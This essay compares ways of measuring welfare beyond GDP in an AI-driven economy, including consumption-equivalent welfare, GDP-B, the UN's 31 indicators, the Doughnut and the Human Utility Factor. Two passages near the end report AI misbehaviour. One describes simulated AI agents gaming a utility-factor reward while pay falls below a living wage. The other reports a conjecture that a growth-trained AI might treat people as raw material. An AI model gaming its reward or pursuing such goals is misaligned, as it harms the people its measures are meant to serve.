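A government that taxed machines and shared out the money would need to know whether people were better off as a result. GDP is a poor guide to that, as its pioneers knew. Simon Kuznets, who estimated American national income for Congress during the Depression, warned in 1934 that one could infer little about a nation's welfare from such estimates. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) repeats his warning and notes that economists designed GDP to track changes in the scale of economic activity. Governments, lenders and newspapers later treated it as a measure of progress.

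### What GDP misses and what it still tracks

Some of the gaps between GDP and welfare would matter more in an AI-run economy. If a free AI tutor replaces lessons that cost a family $2,000 a year, and the family works less instead of spending the money on something else, GDP falls by $2,000 even though the child learns as much. If everyone takes Fridays off and output drops by a fifth, GDP records the lost output but not the free day. GDP per head is the same whether people share the income equally or one person has all of it. Repairs after a cyber-attack raise GDP, as Ruan points out. When a country cuts down its forests, GDP includes the timber as output without subtracting the lost trees.

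GDP still correlates with many things people want. According to the UN group, growth pays for schools and health systems, and so indirectly lengthens lives and reduces infant deaths. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) built a broader measure of welfare for 13 countries and found that its correlation with GDP per head was 0.98.

That figure is so high partly because the countries are so different. The richest had more than 64 times the income of the poorest, so the typical gap of about 35% between the two measures hardly changes the ranking. GDP can therefore show that people live better in France than in Malawi, but not whether they live better in France than in the United States. Judging whether a rich country is better off after ten years of AI is more like comparing France with the United States. The UN group gives a recent example from Northern America, where healthy life expectancy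 stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic, although GDP per head grew strongly.

### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Jones and Klenow imagine someone who will live a whole life in one country without knowing in advance whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, long-lived or not. They ask what fraction of American consumption would make a random American life exactly as attractive as a random life in France. The simple version of their answer, λ, is:

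log λ = (e − e\*) ÷ e\* × u + log(c ÷ c\*) + v − v\* − ½(σ² − σ\*²)

The starred terms are American and the others French.

- e is life expectancy, and u is the value of one year of life in France.
- c is average consumption, including what the government provides.
- v is the burden of work, equal to −7.1 × (annual hours per person ÷ 5,840)². The 5,840 is 16 waking hours a day for a year.
- σ measures how unequal consumption is (it is the standard deviation of its logarithm).

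Jones and Klenow measure welfare by expected utility, using the logarithm of consumption. They set the value of a year of life so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with other studies.

In 2005, French income per head was 67% of the American level, and consumption per head was just under 60%. But life expectancy was 80.1 years in France and 77.4 in the United States. The French worked an average of 535 hours a year per person, counting children and pensioners, compared with 877 for Americans. Consumption was also more equal in France, with a σ of 0.42 compared with 0.54. The table adds up these effects, first with the simple formula and then with Jones and Klenow's fuller calculation from household surveys.

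| Contribution to log λ | Simple formula | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Smaller share of income consumed | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Longer lives | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Fewer hours of work | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| More equal consumption | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| More equal hours | Not counted | +0.12 |
| Total | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| French welfare, as a share of American | 80% | 92% |

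Both versions put France much closer to the United States than GDP does. The more detailed survey data add 12 percentage points to France's figure, mostly by accounting for how evenly people share work.

By the same method, China's welfare was 6.3% of the American level, while its income was 10.1%. The largest reason for the gap was that Chinese people consumed a small share of what they produced. Jones and Klenow acknowledge that heavy investment can raise consumption later if the economy is below the golden rule, the level of investment that maximizes long-run consumption. But their index uses one year's data at a time. Their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016) lists poor handling of transitions among the index's limits, and an AI investment boom would be a transition.

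To find the 7.1 in their measure of leisure, Jones and Klenow assume that the average American aged 25 to 55 works exactly as long as they want to at their after-tax wage. An hour off is worth more than in the formula if competition for status keeps people at work, and less if fixed schedules keep them from working more.

The way the formula values life is also awkward. A life expectancy of 61 lowers South Africa's score more than a life expectancy of 50 lowers Malawi's, because the formula values each lost year by how well people in that country live. Jones and Klenow also try valuing the lost years at American living standards, which makes the poorest countries' scores much lower. They assume that people everywhere have the same preferences, and they leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

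By their measure, welfare grew by 3.1% a year on average between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2.1%. Longer lives accounted for the difference. So output can grow more slowly than welfare as well as faster.

### Consumer surplus and GDP-B

Jones and Klenow take consumption from the national accounts, so they miss goods that people use without paying. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) try to include these goods in *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits). They estimate how much a new or free good is worth to its users and how much counting that value would have added to measured economic growth.

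In his slides, Brynjolfsson (2025) explains that the method relies on reservation prices. A good's reservation price is the price at which nobody would buy it. The method treats the launch of a new good as a fall from that price to the actual one. If someone would have paid up to $50 for a service that arrives free, they gain up to $50.

To find these values, the researchers ask people to choose between keeping a product and giving it up for a while for money. They vary the amount and actually carry out some of the choices. If half of Facebook's users would give up Facebook for a month for $40, the median value of a month of Facebook is $40. The 2023 draft of *GDP-B* estimates that Facebook contributes 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American welfare growth, and that better smartphones contribute about 0.63 points.

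Collis and Brynjolfsson have since applied the idea to generative AI. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes their result from late 2024. American users wanted $98 on average to go without the tools for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.33% of GDP, which the blogger found surprisingly small. Usage has grown a lot since then.

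The comparison with GDP gives only a sense of scale. GDP counts what people pay for bread but not how much more they would have paid, so adding the surplus for AI tools alone would overstate their value relative to other goods. People can also ask for more money to give something up than they could pay to keep it. In a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, a sum few could have paid to keep them.

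A bigger problem is that the payment a person would accept to quit a product measures what they would lose if everyone else kept using it. GDP-B would therefore count TikTok as a benefit even to students who would pay to have everyone leave it.

AI tools could produce the same error. Suppose ten students take a course in which only the best three get top marks, and each would want $98 to give up an AI assistant for the month. If the assistant improves everyone's essays equally and teaches them nothing, the same three get top marks with or without it. The survey would show a total benefit of $980 when there is none. Researchers could avoid this by also asking how much people would want to be paid if everyone lost the product together, but that requires a more complicated experiment and wouldn't show how a different technology might have developed.

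### The UN's 31 indicators

Both of these methods produce a sum of money. In May 2025, by contrast, the UN Secretary-General asked 14 experts for a short list of indicators that any country could use alongside GDP. They published it on 7 May 2026.

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Deaths in conflict; people reporting discrimination or harassment; women and girls abused by a partner; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
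| Current well-being (14) | Household disposable income; labour underutilisation; time spent on unpaid housework and care; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; children's reading and mathematics; computer skills; murders; feeling safe after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; fine-particle air pollution; safe drinking water |
| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; income inequality; poverty; women's hourly pay relative to men's; rural people living near an all-season road; overlapping deprivations |
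| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Stock of buildings and equipment; young people without work, education or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

The group preferred indicators that were easy to understand, relevant to policy and already backed by international standards and regular data. Nearly half of those it chose come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect them. The group included only outcomes and left out things that help bring about progress, such as research spending. Many participants in its consultations had warned against politically sensitive or disputed indicators.

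The list has no indicator for leisure. It includes unpaid care, but if a parent cooked less and read more, the indicators would show only the drop in care. But Kaushik Basu, one of the group's two chairs, named "growth in arts and leisure" as a kind of growth worth having, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026).

A list of 31 numbers also can't show whether a country is better off when some rise and others fall. The group discussed a headline figure at length but didn't agree on one. Its report describes two candidates. The first is household disposable income per head, adjusted up if income is more equal than in the median country and down if it is less equal. The second also subtracts for poor health, dirty air and other shortfalls, but economists don't yet have good estimates of how much people would pay to avoid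 some of these.

Governments are now negotiating over the proposal. More than 160 governments, organisations and researchers sent in comments over the summer, and United Nations (2026) reports that opinion remains divided over whether to have no headline number, a few or a single index. On 10 November, Spain and Malaysia, which are leading the talks, set out a timetable for reaching a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain already tracks 59 indicators of its own.

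### Proposals made for AI-driven growth

The UN group thinks it would be "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP, but it designed its list for economies in general. Three recent papers focus on AI.

Ruan's flourishing theory has the widest scope, covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It defines value as the lasting difference something makes to people's ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. It also sets minimum standards, so a gain in entertainment can't make up for pushing anyone below a basic level of health or freedom from manipulation.

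In one of Ruan's examples, two firms install the same AI system and halve the labour needed for each unit of output. One dismisses staff and monitors the rest. The other phases in the change, shares profits and shortens the working week. The firms have similar productivity figures but affect people's lives very differently, so Ruan argues for assessing the value of the AI system and the institution around it together.

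For national accounts, Ruan would keep GDP and add four layers: a profile of how people are doing, a breakdown by group that checks whether each meets the minimum levels, an account of how far AI's output has improved people's lives, and a balance sheet of risks and resources. Nobody can compute these layers yet, and Ruan deliberately gives no equations, arguing that people should settle the value judgements first. Some parts may never be easy to measure, including a society's "collective expansion of consciousness", by which Ruan means its shared capacity for reflection, moral concern and cooperation.

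In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject maximising altogether. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which opposes pursuing GDP growth in rich countries. They want societies to aim for enough of several things at once without pushing any to the extreme. They measure this with the Doughnut, devised by the economist Kate Raworth. A good economy stays between the Doughnut's inner ring, which marks the minimum that people need in areas such as health, education and employment, and its outer ring, which marks limits on pressures such as climate change and water use.

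Researchers can already compute the Doughnut, and O'Neill and colleagues show worldwide results for 2022. Their picture of AI's effects is only hypothetical. It shows better health and education, worse employment and equality, and more water use. The Doughnut also doesn't distinguish between choices inside the rings, so once everyone has enough, it can't rank a society with a fifteen-hour week above one with a forty-hour week.

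O'Neill and colleagues add that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth itself, and might come to treat people as raw material. They don't explain how this would happen. Firms train AI systems to please customers and make money, and no firm aims to raise GDP. Their argument is stronger about competition between AI companies, which can push them to neglect safety regardless of what national statistics measure.

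The third proposal is a formula. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies three scores:

utility factor = agency × well-being × economic stability

Agency depends on employment, on what happens to the hours automation frees, and on whether workers earn a living wage. Well-being rises with time for family and rest. Economic stability rises with GDP per head and falls with inequality. Because the scores are multiplied together, a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Kandasamy wants regulators to use the result to decide how much automation a country can absorb.

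The formula's numbers aren't yet reliable. The crucial quantity is the share of freed hours that goes to family and rest. Kandasamy estimates it at 10% for the United States from spending on job programmes and the reach of union agreements, neither of which measures how people spend their time. He reports that automation there does harm unless the share exceeds about 42%, but his equation for this threshold gives 24% with the values he lists.

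*GAGI* (2026) uses a companion index that adjusts GDP per head for inequality in the G7 economies. It finds that the index has fallen further behind GDP since 2022, as AI investment took off. But this index has a different flaw. It corrects for inflation twice, because it takes GDP that is already adjusted for inflation and divides it by consumer prices. With inflation at 2% a year, the index would fall 18% behind GDP in a decade even if nothing else changed. Prices surged in 2021 and 2022, which could explain much of the gap without AI. Kandasamy defends the double correction as deliberate, because the two price indices cover different goods.

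### One imagined decade

Suppose that over ten years an economy's output doubles from 100 to 200, and all of the increase goes into new machines. Consumption, including what the government provides, stays at 80. Hours of work fall by 39%, from the American average in Jones and Klenow's data to the French one, so a 40-hour week becomes about 24 hours. Everyone shares in the free time. Life expectancy and inequality don't change, and firms keep the extra profits. People also get a free AI service that they would want to be paid 2 units a year to give up.

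| Measure | Change over the decade |
|---|---|
| GDP | +100% |
| GDP plus the value of the free service | +102% |
| Jones and Klenow's simple formula | +11% |
| Household disposable income, adjusted for inequality | 0% |
| UN dashboard | More buildings and equipment; free time not counted |
| Doughnut | No gain in goods for the poor; probably more pressure on the environment |
| Ruan's profile | No figure; much output, little of it turned into better lives |
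| Human Utility Factor | About four times as high |

Jones and Klenow's formula fits the story best, since people have the same goods and more time, and its 11% gain comes entirely from leisure. Adding the free service to GDP makes almost no difference, because the doubling of output is so much larger. The UN's first candidate for a headline figure does not reflect the improvement at all.

The Human Utility Factor rises so much because it multiplies the doubled output by a well-being score that also doubles. It counts all of that output, although none of the increase has reached consumers. Kandasamy calibrated it for productivity gains of at most 6.6%, so this economy is far outside its range. The well-being score alone rises by 104% if people split their extra 16 hours a week evenly between family and rest, whereas Jones and Klenow value the same hours at 11%.

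The results change if the free time comes from layoffs. Suppose 39% of workers lose their jobs, the rest work as long as before, and benefits keep everyone's consumption the same. Jones and Klenow's formula still shows a gain, of about 6%, because it counts all work as a burden and has no term for being unwanted. The UN dashboard does better here, because labour underutilisation would rise and life satisfaction would probably fall.

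In year ten, nobody can tell from these measures whether the machines were worth building. If the machines double consumption in the following decade, Jones and Klenow's index will double too. But in year ten, the UN's indicator for buildings and equipment would be the same even if the machines were useless.

### Weights, paternalism and gaming

The gap between 11% and 104% shows how much the result depends on the weights. The UN group describes several ways to choose them and finds fault with each. Equal weights, as in the UN's older Human Development Index, are simple but arbitrary. Statistical methods that derive weights from patterns in the data only hide the value judgement. Panels of experts or citizens make that judgement openly, but their answers depend on who is on the panel and how the question is worded. Weights based on people's own choices seem the fairest, and Jones and Klenow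 come closest to using them. But choices can be hard to observe, and sellers may have shaped them.

A dashboard of separate indicators leaves the weighting to whoever uses it. A minister who looks at 31 indicators and decides to spend more on clean air than on reading lessons has still weighted them, but nobody else can see the weights. With a published formula, critics can at least change the weights and check whether the conclusion still holds.

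Paternalism is a more serious worry for Ruan's theory than for GDP-B, which accepts people's choices as they are. Ruan replies that relying on choices isn't neutral either, because it gives more say to the rich and to whoever influences what people want. On this view, value judgements that the public can contest are better than ones companies make in private. This is a fair answer for health or freedom from manipulation, where most people agree on the minimum, but it is less convincing for spiritual well-being, which a state could hardly score without favouring some ways of life over others.

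Any of these measures could also become a bad target, because an agent that maximises an incomplete measure tends to sacrifice whatever the measure omits. A government that wanted to cut the poverty rate cheaply could give small sums to people just below the poverty line and nothing to the poorest. One that wanted more rural people to live near an all-season road could build roads to villages that needed a clinic instead.

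This happened in Kandasamy's own simulation. He trained AI agents representing government, industry and the population to pursue their interests in an economy with the utility factor as its reward. In the version based on the United States, they pushed automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week. The well-being score more than doubled, and the index rose to between 1.4 and 1.7, well above the 0.9 that Kandasamy had calculated as the best possible there. The index reached this level even though pay had fallen below the living wage and people had too little money to enjoy their plentiful free time.

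Multiplying the scores was supposed to prevent such trade-offs, but it does so only when one score gets close to zero. Kandasamy concludes that regulators should enforce a minimum separately from the index. Ruan's floors and the Doughnut's inner ring have the same purpose. Ruan also suggests rotating the indicators, having independent bodies choose them, and never using a flourishing score as an AI system's reward. These precautions would make gaming harder, though rotating the indicators would also make scores harder to compare over time.

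### From measurement to incentives

Measuring welfare instead of output would not by itself change what businesses do. The owner of a data centre earns money by selling AI answers, and would keep earning it if the government published life satisfaction figures every month. The owner is not trying to raise GDP, so dropping GDP as a national goal would affect the business only through new taxes, laws or public spending.

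The UN group admits that earlier alternatives to GDP have had little political effect. GDP is a single familiar number, and governments have written it into laws, budgets and the terms of loans. The group finds that other measures last when they become part of routine decisions. New Zealand and Ireland have prepared budgets around well-being, the Dutch government reports on it to parliament, and the British Treasury's rules for appraising projects include it. These examples show that governments can adopt such measures, but the group offers little evidence on how much they changed government spending.

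O'Neill and colleagues go furthest in changing incentives. Besides new measures of welfare, they propose caps on energy and materials, a job guarantee, shorter working hours and non-profit ownership of the main AI laboratories. A cap on data centres' electricity use would bind their owners regardless of what national statistics showed. But it would also stop useful computing as well as wasteful computing, unless owners could trade their allowances or pay a tax instead. Ruan proposes that firms publish a second set of accounts and test large AI projects for their effects on people. Firms would have little reason to fail their own projects unless investors or regulators insisted.

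Governments would also need welfare figures sooner. Many countries publish GDP every quarter, while several of the UN's indicators arrive two to four years late. An economy that doubled its output in a decade would grow by 15% to 32% during that delay.
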